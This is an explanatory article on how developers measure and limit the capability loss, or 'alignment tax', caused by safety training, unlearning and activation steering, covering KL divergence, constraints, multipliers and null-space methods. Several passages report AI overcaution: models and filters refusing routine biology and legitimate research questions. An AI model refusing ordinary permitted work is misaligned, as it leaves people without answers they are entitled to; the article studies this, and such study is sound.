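# Limiting the loss of capabilities when language models are changed for safety

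## Safety interventions and their side effects

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often change a trained model to make it safer. They may train it to refuse dangerous requests, remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, or alter its internal activity while it runs. Each of these is an intervention, a deliberate change to a model's weights or activations made to alter one target behaviour. Interventions can also damage other abilities. A model trained to refuse one kind of question may get worse at arithmetic, or at harmless questions on a related subject. Developers therefore choose a way to measure this damage and set a limit on how much an intervention may cause.

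### Probabilities, weights and activations

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris", a little on words such as "a", and next to none on "purple". To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes a fresh set for the following position. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training of language models, gives the rule for texts of any length. For a text of three tokens it comes to

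$$p_\theta(a, b, c) = p_\theta(a) \cdot p_\theta(b \mid a) \cdot p_\theta(c \mid a, b)$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the tokens in order, the upright bar means "given", and *θ* stands for the model's weights. Training on text means adjusting *θ* so that real text becomes more probable. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs about 0.69, and one to which it gave one in a hundred costs about 4.6.

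The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, with weights that set the strength of each connection. Activations are the numbers the nodes produce when the network processes a particular text, so they differ from text to text, while the weights stay the same unless somebody retrains the model.

Developers first train a network on a large body of text to produce a base model, then refine it in several further stages called post-training. Much safety work happens in these later stages. To tell what an intervention did, researchers compare the changed model with a reference model, which is the model as it stood before the intervention, often kept as a saved copy of the weights. The choice of copy affects what the comparison measures. Suppose a developer teaches a base model to follow instructions and then teaches it to refuse dangerous ones.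 Comparing the final model with the base model measures the combined effect of both stages, so researchers need to compare it with the instruction-following version to isolate the effect of the refusal training.

### Three kinds of intervention

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a model's weights by rewarding whole responses. Lambert describes three basic steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect human judgements about which of several responses is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Then they have the language model generate responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Other AI systems can supply some or all of the judgements instead of people. If the judges prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for a poison,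 the model learns to refuse. But the reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model can score well while getting worse at other things. Lambert warns that pushing this training hard to raise chat scores can severely harm a model's mathematics and coding. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the reference model.

Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Refusal training is less ambitious, since a model that refuses may still hold the knowledge, and a user who finds a way round the refusal can get at it. *The WMDP Benchmark (2024)*, which introduced a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, says an unlearned model should lose the ability to explain how to synthesise anthrax but keep the ability to explain how to culture yeast. Its method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), retrains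 some of the weights so that hazardous text produces activations like those of a novice, while other text produces much the same activations as before.

Activation steering can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. Researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, record the activations at some layer, and subtract one set's average from the other's. The result is a steering vector, a direction in activation space that corresponds to the contrast. While the model is in use, the program multiplies this vector by a number, the steering strength, and adds the result to the activations at that layer. For example, *The WMDP Benchmark* took the activations for a prompt that began "You are a novice at" some hazardous subject and subtracted those for the same prompt with "an expert" in place of "a novice". It then trained the weights towards the shifted activations, so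 steering and unlearning can overlap. Steering is easy to switch off, but in its simplest form the program adds the same vector whatever the user asks, so a vector that encourages refusal affects a question about bread as well as one about nerve gas.

### Intended effects and side effects

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to help with pathogens, and the training works. Later a student asks how influenza viruses enter a cell. The model used to explain this well, but now it gives two vague sentences and a warning. The refusals on pathogens are the intended effect, the change the developer set out to make. The vague answer looks like a side effect, which is any other change in behaviour or ability.

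Whether the vague answer is an intended effect or a side effect depends on what the developer wants. A company that runs a free chatbot for the general public might decide that it wants no detailed virology in the product, and would then consider the vague answer intended. A company that sells the same model to vaccine laboratories would consider it damage.

Biosecurity researchers have built this dependence into their tests. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort 542 prompts into three sets. A model should refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts when they come from general users. It should always answer another 144, which range from plain biology to safe questions on risky subjects. A public model should refuse the remaining 149, on matters such as general methods of virus engineering, but a model for verified scientists should answer them. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues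 (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, reach the same view using different tasks. They argue that better detection of hazards does not settle what to refuse, because the acceptable level of risk depends on human values and on who has access.

A developer therefore has to write down the intended effect before measuring anything, because someone who decides which effects were intended after seeing the results can call any loss intentional.

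Unlearning provides a real case similar to the imagined one. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that applying CUT to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, lowered its accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology, which the researchers had wanted to preserve. They concluded that the method removes too much. The loss occurred in the subject closest to the target, as one would expect. Marshall and colleagues saw a similar pattern in refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a larger share of the dangerous and dual-use prompts than any other model (96.4%), but it answered only 76.3% of the prompts that it should always answer. Its needless refusals clustered in subjects close to the boundary.

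Such refusal rates may not be side effects of training, because many commercial products put a separate filter in front of the model, which can block a request before the model processes it. Wintermute and colleagues, who could distinguish the two kinds of refusal, found that filters accounted for more refusals than models did in most of their 16 set-ups. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of legitimate research tasks and the model declined only 4%. A filter doesn't change the model's weights or activations, so its refusals are not evidence that the model has lost an ability, though they may still leave the user without an answer. These two benchmarks also don't compare a model with its own earlier version. Marshall and colleagues grade only whether a response contains the substance that the prompt asked for, not whether it is accurate, so a model could answer every harmless question, get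 half of them wrong, and still score perfectly on that part of their test.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, sometimes called the safety tax, is the capability that a model loses by becoming safer or better behaved. Papers on language models usually credit the term to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), but it is a little older. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces it to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". In a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Christiano's post sharing the talk, Rohin Shah describes the tax as extra technical cost for safety.

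Askell and colleagues worried that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, so they tested models of different sizes with a long prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On Python programming problems, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, but the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. This was encouraging, though a prompt is about the gentlest way to change a model's behaviour, and the researchers cautioned that stronger interventions might reduce capabilities.

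The usual way to put a number on the tax is to subtract one test score from another. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning (2026)* gives the formula

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where *Φ* is the score on some general set of tests, *θ*<sub>pre</sub> the weights before safety training and *θ*<sub>safe</sub> the weights after it. The result can be very large. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a model of about 7 billion parameters, built for step-by-step reasoning, on examples of short, direct refusals. Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, and its average accuracy on four reasoning tests dropped from 57.8% to 18.5%, a tax of 39.3 points. They then had the model rephrase the same training examples in its own words before learning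 from them. This time accuracy fell only to 48.7%, a tax of 9.1 points, with a safety score of 96.3%. So the tax is not a fixed price for a given amount of safety, at least for this model; much of it came from the way the developers wrote the lesson.

A difference in average scores also hides which capabilities were lost most. In the first of those two runs, the model lost 71 points on a test of competition mathematics and 14 on one of graduate-level science. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of this unevenness. It assumes that models represent safety and each capability as straight directions in the space of activations. Pushing the activations along the safety direction then disturbs a capability by an amount that depends on the angle *α* between the two directions, and Young defines the tax rate for that capability as cos² *α*. At 90 degrees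 the rate is zero and the capability is not disturbed. At 60 degrees it is 0.25, and at 0 degrees it is 1, so any gain in safety moves the capability too. Young presents the theory's fit with earlier experiments as an illustration, not proof.

The standard argument for minding the tax, even for people who care mainly about safety, is that it can limit adoption. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, states: "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." If the safe version of a model is clearly worse at its job, developers have a reason to release the other version, and customers have a reason to look for it. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the researcher's blog bede.im, gives a small example. Claude Opus 5.5 refused a routine question about breaking open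 human cells in clinical samples. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, answered it, and a molecular biologist gave the best of their answers 85%. A scientist who is refused in this way has an obvious reason to switch to an open-weight model, though this was one question with one grader, and the refusal may well have come from a filter.

Lost capability is not the only thing that can deter a developer from using a safety technique. *Alignment Pretraining (2026)* counts the difficulty of implementing a technique as part of the tax, and the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry includes any additional cost of making an AI system aligned. The entry also describes Christiano's distinction between persuading developers to accept the tax and finding ways to reduce it. A budget for side effects helps reduce the tax in the narrower sense of lost capability.

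### Four ways to measure the loss

To set a budget, a developer needs a number that can stand for the side effect. Four measures are in common use.

KL divergence to the reference model is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. It is zero when the models agree exactly, and computing it doesn't require a list of correct answers.

Held-out perplexity measures how well the changed model predicts ordinary text it was not trained on. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

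Benchmark retention is the changed model's score on a standard test, such as a set of biology or mathematics exam questions, divided by the reference model's score on the same test.

A behavioural invariance suite is a set of prompts on which the changed model should respond as the reference model did. The developer checks each response individually, so that an improvement on one prompt cannot hide a loss on another.

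## Constraints, penalties and checks after the fact

Once developers have chosen a measure of the side effect, they have to decide how to use it. Write *S*(*θ*) for the safety gain of a model with weights *θ*, and *D*(*θ*) for its side effect, measured against the reference model. A hard constraint makes the budget, *ε*, part of the problem that training has to solve:

$$\max_\theta \; S(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

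A model over budget does not count as a solution, however safe it is. A penalty charges for the side effect instead:

$$\max_\theta \; S(\theta) - \beta D(\theta)$$

Here *β* is a fixed positive number, and the formula no longer includes the budget. A larger *β* gives a smaller side effect, but the developer doesn't know how small until training ends.

The third option is a check after the fact. The developer trains the model, measures *D*, and rejects the model if *D* exceeds *ε*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for bad behaviour that spreads beyond the task on which a model was trained, includes a similar check. It flags a model whose capability score falls more than 5 percentage points below its base model's. Researchers can treat the flag as a warning that lost ability might explain the odd behaviour, but it does not bar the model from use. A check can use any measure,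 including slow ones that need human graders. But it shows only whether the model passes, and a developer whose model fails has to change something and train again.

### The multiplier as a price

The constraint and the penalty often lead to the same model. Going from the penalty to the constraint requires no assumptions. If *θ*<sub>β</sub> is the best model under a penalty *β*, it also solves the constrained problem whose budget is its own side effect, *D*(*θ*<sub>β</sub>), because a safer model with an equal or smaller side effect would have scored higher under the penalty.

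Going the other way, from a budget to a penalty, takes a Lagrange multiplier, a number *λ* ≥ 0 that folds the constraint into the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = S(\theta) - \lambda \, (D(\theta) - \varepsilon)$$

If a model is the best that uses up the whole budget, no small change to its weights can raise *S* without raising *D*. The gradients of *S* and *D*, the directions in which each rises fastest, must therefore line up, so that ∇*S* = *λ*∇*D*. The penalty problem reaches its optimum where ∇*S* = *β*∇*D*, which is the same condition when *β* = *λ*.

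The multiplier is also the price of budget. Let *S*\*(*ε*) be the largest safety gain available within budget *ε*, and raise the budget by a small amount d*ε*. The best model shifts by some d*θ* that spends the extra, so ∇*D*·d*θ* = d*ε*. The safety gain then rises by ∇*S*·d*θ* = *λ*∇*D*·d*θ* = *λ* d*ε*, which gives

$$\frac{dS^*}{d\varepsilon} = \lambda$$

Each unit added to the budget increases safety by *λ* units. A developer can fix this rate by setting *β* and accept whatever total side effect results, or fix the total by setting *ε* and accept the resulting rate. If the best model does not use up the budget, *λ* is zero and a larger budget would not improve safety.

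### A worked example

Suppose that a reference model behaves safely 20% of the time, and that safe behaviour earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The developer measures the side effect by KL divergence, averaged over the changed model's own responses. Write *p*(*y*) for the probability that the changed model gives to a response *y*, *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) for the reference model's, and *r*(*y*) for the reward. The penalised objective is

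$$\sum_y p(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the optimum the derivative with respect to each *p*(*y*) has to equal the same constant. That makes *r*(*y*) − *β* ln(*p*(*y*)/*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) the same for every response, and solving for *p*(*y*) gives

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

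where *Z* is whatever number makes the total 1. The best model is the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/*β*). All safe responses get the same factor, so they keep their proportions among themselves.

With *β* = 1 the factor is *e*, about 2.72. The safe responses have a weight of 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 against 0.8 for the rest, which makes their share about 40%. The KL divergence is 0.405 ln(0.405/0.2) + 0.595 ln(0.595/0.8), or 0.11 nats. The same sums for other values of *β* give:

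| *β* | Safe behaviour | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 1.27 |

Lowering *β* from 1 to 0.5 increases the divergence by another 0.37 nats and the share of safe behaviour by 24 percentage points. That is about 0.67 of reward per nat, which lies between the two values of *β*, as it should if *β* is the reward gained per extra nat at each setting. Perfectly safe behaviour would require a divergence of ln 5, about 1.61 nats, and every budget below that has a matching *β*. But a developer who starts with a budget of 0.47 nats does not know in advance that the matching *β* is 0.5, so some RLHF systems adjust *β* during training to hold the divergence near a target.

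### Where the link fails

The example works in both directions because each extra nat adds less safety than the one before. More generally, the link holds for convex problems, but training a neural network is rarely convex. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small counterexample. The problem is to find the number *x* between 0 and π/2 that minimises a loss, cos *x*, while keeping a constrained quantity, sin *x*, at or below *ε*.

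When *ε* = 0.6, the best choice has sin *x* = 0.6 and a loss of 0.8, so the multiplier is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This correctly gives the rate at which a slightly larger budget reduces the loss, but using 0.75 as a penalty coefficient gives the wrong answer. At the correct *x*, the penalised total cos *x* + 0.75 sin *x* equals 1.25, its highest value in the range. The lowest is at *x* = π/2, where sin *x* is 1 and far over budget. Any coefficient below 1 leads to that same point, and any coefficient above 1 leads to *x* = 0, where the loss is greatest. This happens because each further increase in sin *x* reduces the loss by more than the last, so a fixed coefficient always favours one end of the range.

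Even where a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take several full training runs. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, a network had to use only half of its weights, and the search took seven runs. In another test, they tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude and none met the target, although they acknowledge that a finer search might have found one that did. A method that adjusted the multiplier during training reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes tried.

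Their other objection to penalties, which may matter most for safety work, is about accountability. Anyone can see when a developer raises a stated budget from 2 points to 4, but lowering a penalty coefficient has the same effect and looks like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit mere preferences, and that a constraint met on the training data may fail on new data. A developer who trains under a constraint therefore still needs to check the model afterwards on data not used in training.

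### Primal-dual unlearning

In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) apply a hard constraint to unlearning. Their method minimises a loss on the forget set (the material to be removed) while keeping the loss on the retain set (the material to be kept) at or below a limit, *ε*. They set *ε* at (1 + *α*) times the reference model's retain loss. If that loss is 2.0 and the developer allows a 10% rise (*α* = 0.1), *ε* is 2.2.

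The forget loss works on logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. It is the squared gap between the highest logit and the average one. When it reaches zero, all tokens are equally likely and the model is guessing. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start from the reference model's weights and an initial multiplier *λ*.
2. Draw a small batch from each set and compute the forget loss and the retain loss.
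3. Take one gradient step on the weights to reduce the forget loss plus *λ* times the retain loss.
4. During a warm-up period, leave *λ* alone. Up to this point the method is an ordinary penalty.
5. After the warm-up, follow each weight step by adding to *λ* a small multiple of (retain loss − *ε*). If the result is negative, set *λ* to zero.
6. Repeat for a fixed number of passes through the data, then return the weights.

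The name comes from optimisation theory, in which the weights are the primal variables and the multiplier is the dual one. Suppose *λ* is 1, the step size is 0.1 and *ε* is 2.2. A batch with a retain loss of 2.5 is above *ε* and raises *λ* to 1.03, while a batch with a loss of 2.0 is below *ε* and lowers *λ* to 0.98. The penalty on side effects therefore keeps increasing for as long as the retain loss stays above *ε*.

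The guarantee behind this scheme assumes that both losses are convex in the model's output probabilities and that some model satisfies the constraint by some margin. The reference model does so whenever *α* is positive. But the algorithm searches over weights, and the losses are not convex in the weights, so Entesari and colleagues rely on large networks being flexible enough for the theory to hold approximately. The algorithm also stops at a preset point, without a final check that the retain loss is within its limit.

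Limiting average loss gave mixed results. On questions about invented authors, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forgot nearly everything it was meant to (a score of 0.96 out of 1), and its general score rose from 0.628 to 0.725. On BBC news articles, a 7-billion-parameter model's score for retained knowledge fell from 0.555 to 0.397, the lowest of all the methods compared, so the limit evidently did not protect what that test measured. The comparison with penalties is also weaker than it looks, because every rival method ran with its trade-off coefficient fixed at 1, and a tuned penalty might have done better.

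### Making forgetting the constraint

*SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) swaps the two roles. It minimises the retain loss on condition that the forget loss reaches at least a threshold *α* (a different quantity from the allowance above). The multiplier now sets the pressure to forget, growing while the forget loss is below *α* and shrinking once the threshold is met. If the multiplier reaches zero, the forgetting updates stop and training only minimises the retain loss. In primal-dual unlearning, by contrast, the pressure to forget continues even after the model has forgotten enough. SAUL also evaluates both losses at slightly altered weights, so that a small later change is less likely to undo the result.

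Choi and colleagues compared SAUL with primal-dual unlearning on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 1% of the invented authors. On questions the model should still answer, it scored 81.9 before unlearning, 72.8 after SAUL and 66.2 after primal-dual unlearning. SAUL also forgot more. Its answers about the forgotten authors overlapped the true ones by 0.02, compared with 0.17 for primal-dual unlearning. When the researchers removed only the adaptive multiplier, the retained score dropped to 57.3, so much of the benefit seems to come from stopping the unlearning at the right time.

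SAUL, however, minimizes the retain loss without setting a limit on side effects. It reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge questions of the WMDP benchmark to near chance, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, also fell from 58.1% to 54.2%. A developer willing to lose at most 2 points would have learned only from a later check that the loss exceeded that limit. Which quantity to constrain depends on which requirement is fixed. A company that must remove certain knowledge would constrain the forgetting, and one that must not degrade its product would constrain the loss of ability. If a company imposes both limits, there may be no model that satisfies them. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign of this.

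### Null-space methods

Null-space methods restrict the direction of the change instead of penalizing it. They allow only updates that leave performance on general tasks unchanged to first order, so the side effect of a small step shrinks with the square of the step size.

The best-known case for safety training is null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO), which Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. Consider one layer with a weight matrix *W*. Feed the model general questions and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix *K*. The layer's outputs are *WK*. If an update Δ satisfies Δ*K* = 0, then

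$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

and the layer treats those inputs exactly as before. If, say, general questions only ever used the first of two input coordinates, training could freely change the weights attached to the second.

To find the unused directions, Niu and colleagues recorded activations on 1,000 questions about common sense, mathematics and code. They computed the eigenvectors of *KK*<sup>T</sup>, whose eigenvalues show how heavily the recorded inputs use each direction. In practice, few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so they treated any direction with an eigenvalue below 0.0005 as unused. They then trained the model with rewards for safe answers, and projected every gradient onto the unused directions before applying it.

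Harmful answers fell sharply, with little loss of capability. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer fell from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B. Qwen's accuracy on the MATH benchmark was almost unchanged, going from 74.8% to 75.1%. The researchers put the largest loss on any general test at 2.67%, but their figures for Llama 3 show a slightly larger drop in its win rate on instruction-following, from 96.2% to 93.2%.

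They also trained the same models with a KL penalty in place of the projection. The penalty protected general ability but gave up much of the safety gain. This is evidence against the penalty at its default strength of 0.1, but weaker evidence against penalties in general, since other strengths would have traded off ability and safety differently. The projection involves a similar trade-off. Recording more general questions, or lowering the cut-off, preserved more ability but left the model less safe. The cut-off therefore limits the loss of ability, but a developer can't tell from its value how much ability will be lost.

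First-order protection can weaken as training continues. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which harmless fine-tuning erodes safety. It proves that, under certain conditions, training that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions will curve back into them. The drift grows with the square of training time and the damage with the square of the drift, so doubling the training time multiplies the early damage by at least about 16. NSPO is less exposed to this than methods that only set the initial direction, because it projects every gradient. A more likely weakness is that it may not protect general tasks unlike the 1,000 recorded questions.

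Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, found another problem in classifiers. They used projection to hold the average loss on the forget set steady while they repaired related knowledge. Accuracy on the forget set still rose, because some examples became easy again while others became much harder. Losses of 0.1 and 3.9, for example, have the same mean as losses of 2 and 2. Any limit on an average can fail in this way. The researchers addressed the problem by penalising changes in the whole distribution of losses.

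### The elliptic trade-off

How much safety a null-space method can gain depends on how far safety and capability overlap. Young, whose tax rate cos² *α* appeared in the previous section, also derives the full trade-off. The derivation keeps the assumption that safety and capability are straight directions at an angle *α*, and adds that the intervention shifts the activations by a distance of at most *B*. The largest safety gain for a given change in capability is

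$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha \sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

A positive Δ<sub>C</sub> is a gain in capability and a negative one is a loss. The formula follows from splitting the shift into two parts. The part along the capability direction is Δ<sub>C</sub>, which leaves at most √(*B*² − Δ<sub>C</sub>²) at right angles to it. The safety direction has components cos *α* and sin *α* along those two parts. A plot of the change in safety against the change in capability traces part of an ellipse. *B*, which Young calls a budget, limits how far the activations move, not how much harm results.

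At 90 degrees the developer can have the full safety gain, *B*, without losing capability. At 120 degrees the directions partly conflict. A null-space method, which requires Δ<sub>C</sub> = 0, gets 0.87*B*, and gaining the remaining 0.13*B* of safety means losing 0.5*B* of capability. The extra safety gained per unit of additional capability loss allowed starts at 0.5 and falls to zero, so here a penalty and a constraint do agree. At 180 degrees every gain in safety brings an equal loss of capability. Near 0 degrees, safety and capability rise together by the paper's own definitions, although Young describes this as the hard case. The tax rate doesn't distinguish 0 from 180 degrees, because cos² *α* is the same at both angles.

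The evidence for straight, separable directions is mixed. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models. They found that later updates along the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights amplified both mathematical skill and harmfulness. Removing those directions from an update that mixed mathematics with harmful examples lowered mathematical accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness no faster. This is compatible with Young's argument, which requires safety to have a direction but doesn't require that direction to be separate from those of capabilities. It suggests, however, that the angle between safety and capability directions is often far from 90 degrees.

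Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, report results that are harder to reconcile with the theory. They extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions with missing information, and found that most pairs lay roughly 53 to 66 degrees apart. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportion. If that proportion depended on angles, one would expect it to vary among directions this different. The directions could all happen to make the same angle with whatever direction governs harmless answers, but the theory doesn't predict that.

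The type of model matters too. In earlier work on chat models, removing a single refusal direction had little effect on other abilities. When *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) repeated this on four models built for step-by-step reasoning, the models typically lost 5% to 30% of their scores on harmless reasoning tests. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a stress test for steering methods, reports that overlap with capability directions partly explains which methods do more damage. Measuring this overlap beforehand may help a developer choose which abilities to test first, but it can't yet replace the tests.

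## KL divergence to a reference model

Developers build KL divergence into training more often than any of the other three measures. The worked example in the previous section applied it to a single choice between safe and unsafe behaviour, but applying it to a language model that writes long responses takes more care.

### One token and a whole response

Suppose a prompt asks a yes-or-no question. The reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1, and the changed model gives each 0.5. For a single token, the KL divergence of the changed model from the reference model is

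$$D = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{p_{\text{ref}}(v)}$$

where *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary. Here it comes to 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Individual terms can be negative, but the total never is.

The definition for a whole response is the same, with the sum running over all possible responses *y* instead of all tokens. Since the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio splits into a sum:

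$$\ln \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \ln \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where *y*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t* and *y*<sub><t</sub> is everything before it. Now average over responses that the changed model writes. At each position, hold the earlier tokens fixed and average over the next one, which gives the one-token divergence after that opening. The divergence for the response is therefore the expected sum of the token values, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write it:

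$$D_{\text{response}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\sum_t D_t(y_{<t})\Big]$$

Small per-token divergences add up over a long response. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, the changed model typically gives the tokens it writes about 1% more probability than the reference model would. Over 1,000 tokens, the divergence is 10 nats, and the typical response is *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times more probable under the changed model.

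### Direction, prompts and scope

A reported KL figure means little unless the reader knows which model generated the text, which prompts the researchers used, and whether the figure covers one token or a whole response.

The formulas above give reverse KL, which averages over text from the changed model. Forward KL averages over text from the reference model and swaps the two probabilities in the ratio. For the yes-or-no question, forward KL is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats, compared with 0.51 for reverse KL.

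The gap can be much wider. Suppose the reference model gives a certain useful answer 20% of the time, and the changed model never gives it but keeps all its other answers in proportion. Reverse KL is only ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, because samples from the changed model never include the missing answer. Forward KL is infinite. If the changed model instead writes something that the reference model never would, reverse KL is infinite. Forward KL is thus more sensitive to lost behaviour and reverse KL to new behaviour. This seems a good reason to use forward KL when the concern is lost ability. However, reinforcement learning mostly uses reverse KL, which is convenient because training already samples from the changed model. The names also vary between papers, and Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the direction that most other papers on this subject call "forward".

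The choice of prompts can matter even more, because the divergence varies by prompt and researchers report an average over a set of them. If refusal training causes a divergence of 5 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the others, the average is 0.05 nats. The average might be zero if the set contains only harmless prompts. Most of the divergence on dangerous prompts is the intended effect, so researchers who want to limit side effects should measure divergence on prompts where the model is not supposed to change.

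Finally, researchers choose whether to report the divergence at a single token, the average per token, or the total for the response. Measuring only the first token can miss large differences, since two models may both open with "Sure" and then write quite different things. The result also depends on which text researchers average over. Per-token reverse KL values add up to the reverse KL of a response only on text that the changed model wrote, and on a fixed set of human-written documents they add up to neither the forward nor the reverse KL.

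Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, report a figure for which all three choices are clear. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to write positive film reviews, then had it continue 512 reviews from their first two to eight tokens. The reverse KL for whole continuations, averaged over those prompts, was 6.76 nats.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

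At a single token, a program can compute the divergence exactly by summing over the vocabulary. Summing over whole responses is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>50</sup> possible responses of just ten tokens, and responses have no fixed maximum length. Amini and colleagues point out that we should not expect an efficient exact method for neural networks, since the problem is already hard for some much simpler language models.

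Researchers therefore estimate the divergence from samples. The code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, does it in three steps. The changed model writes a response, both models score each of its tokens, and the program adds up the differences in log-probability. This is the estimator known as K1. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that many training programs follow, compares it with an alternative called K3. Writing *w* for the ratio *p*<sub>ref</sub>/*p* on the sampled text, the two are

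$$K1 = -\ln w \qquad\qquad K3 = w - 1 - \ln w$$

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning they average to the true divergence over many samples. K1 does so by definition. K3 adds *w* − 1, which averages to zero because the average of *w* over the changed model's samples is the sum of *p* × *p*<sub>ref</sub>/*p*, which is 1. In the yes-or-no example, a sampled "Yes" gives −0.59 for K1 and 0.21 for K3, and a sampled "No" gives 1.61 and 0.81. Both estimators average 0.51, but the K3 values are closer together, and K3 can never be negative. The added term averages to zero only if the tokens were sampled from the changed model, a condition also given in *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for the PyTorch programming library.

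Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation for a single sample was 20 times the true value for K1 and 1.4 times for K3. At 0.5 nats the figures were 2 and 1.7, so K3 had little advantage left. Amini and colleagues found that K1 varied less than K3 on their film reviews. With one continuation per prompt, K1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and K3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Occasionally the changed model wrote a negative review that the reference model was far more likely to write, which made *w* enormous, and numerical errors made K3's average inaccurate. K3 may therefore be unreliable on whole responses, but training programs usually apply it token by token, where the ratios are less extreme.

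Amini and colleagues recommend combining sampling with exact calculation. The changed model writes a response, and at every position the program computes the exact one-token divergence over the whole vocabulary. The sum of these divergences is an unbiased estimate that is never negative, and its standard deviation in the same test was 0.11. The method adds little computation, because the models already compute all those probabilities to write and score the text.

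### Estimators inside training

A developer needs only the value of the divergence to check a model after training. Training with a KL penalty requires the gradient of the divergence, and an estimator that gives the right value on average can still give the wrong gradient on average.

The model's weights affect both the log-ratio for a given response and how often the model writes that response, and both affect the divergence. If a developer adds the estimate to the loss, the program differentiates the formula on the sampled text, so the gradient includes only the first effect. If the developer instead subtracts the estimate from the reward, the program treats it as a fixed number for each response, so the gradient includes only the second effect.

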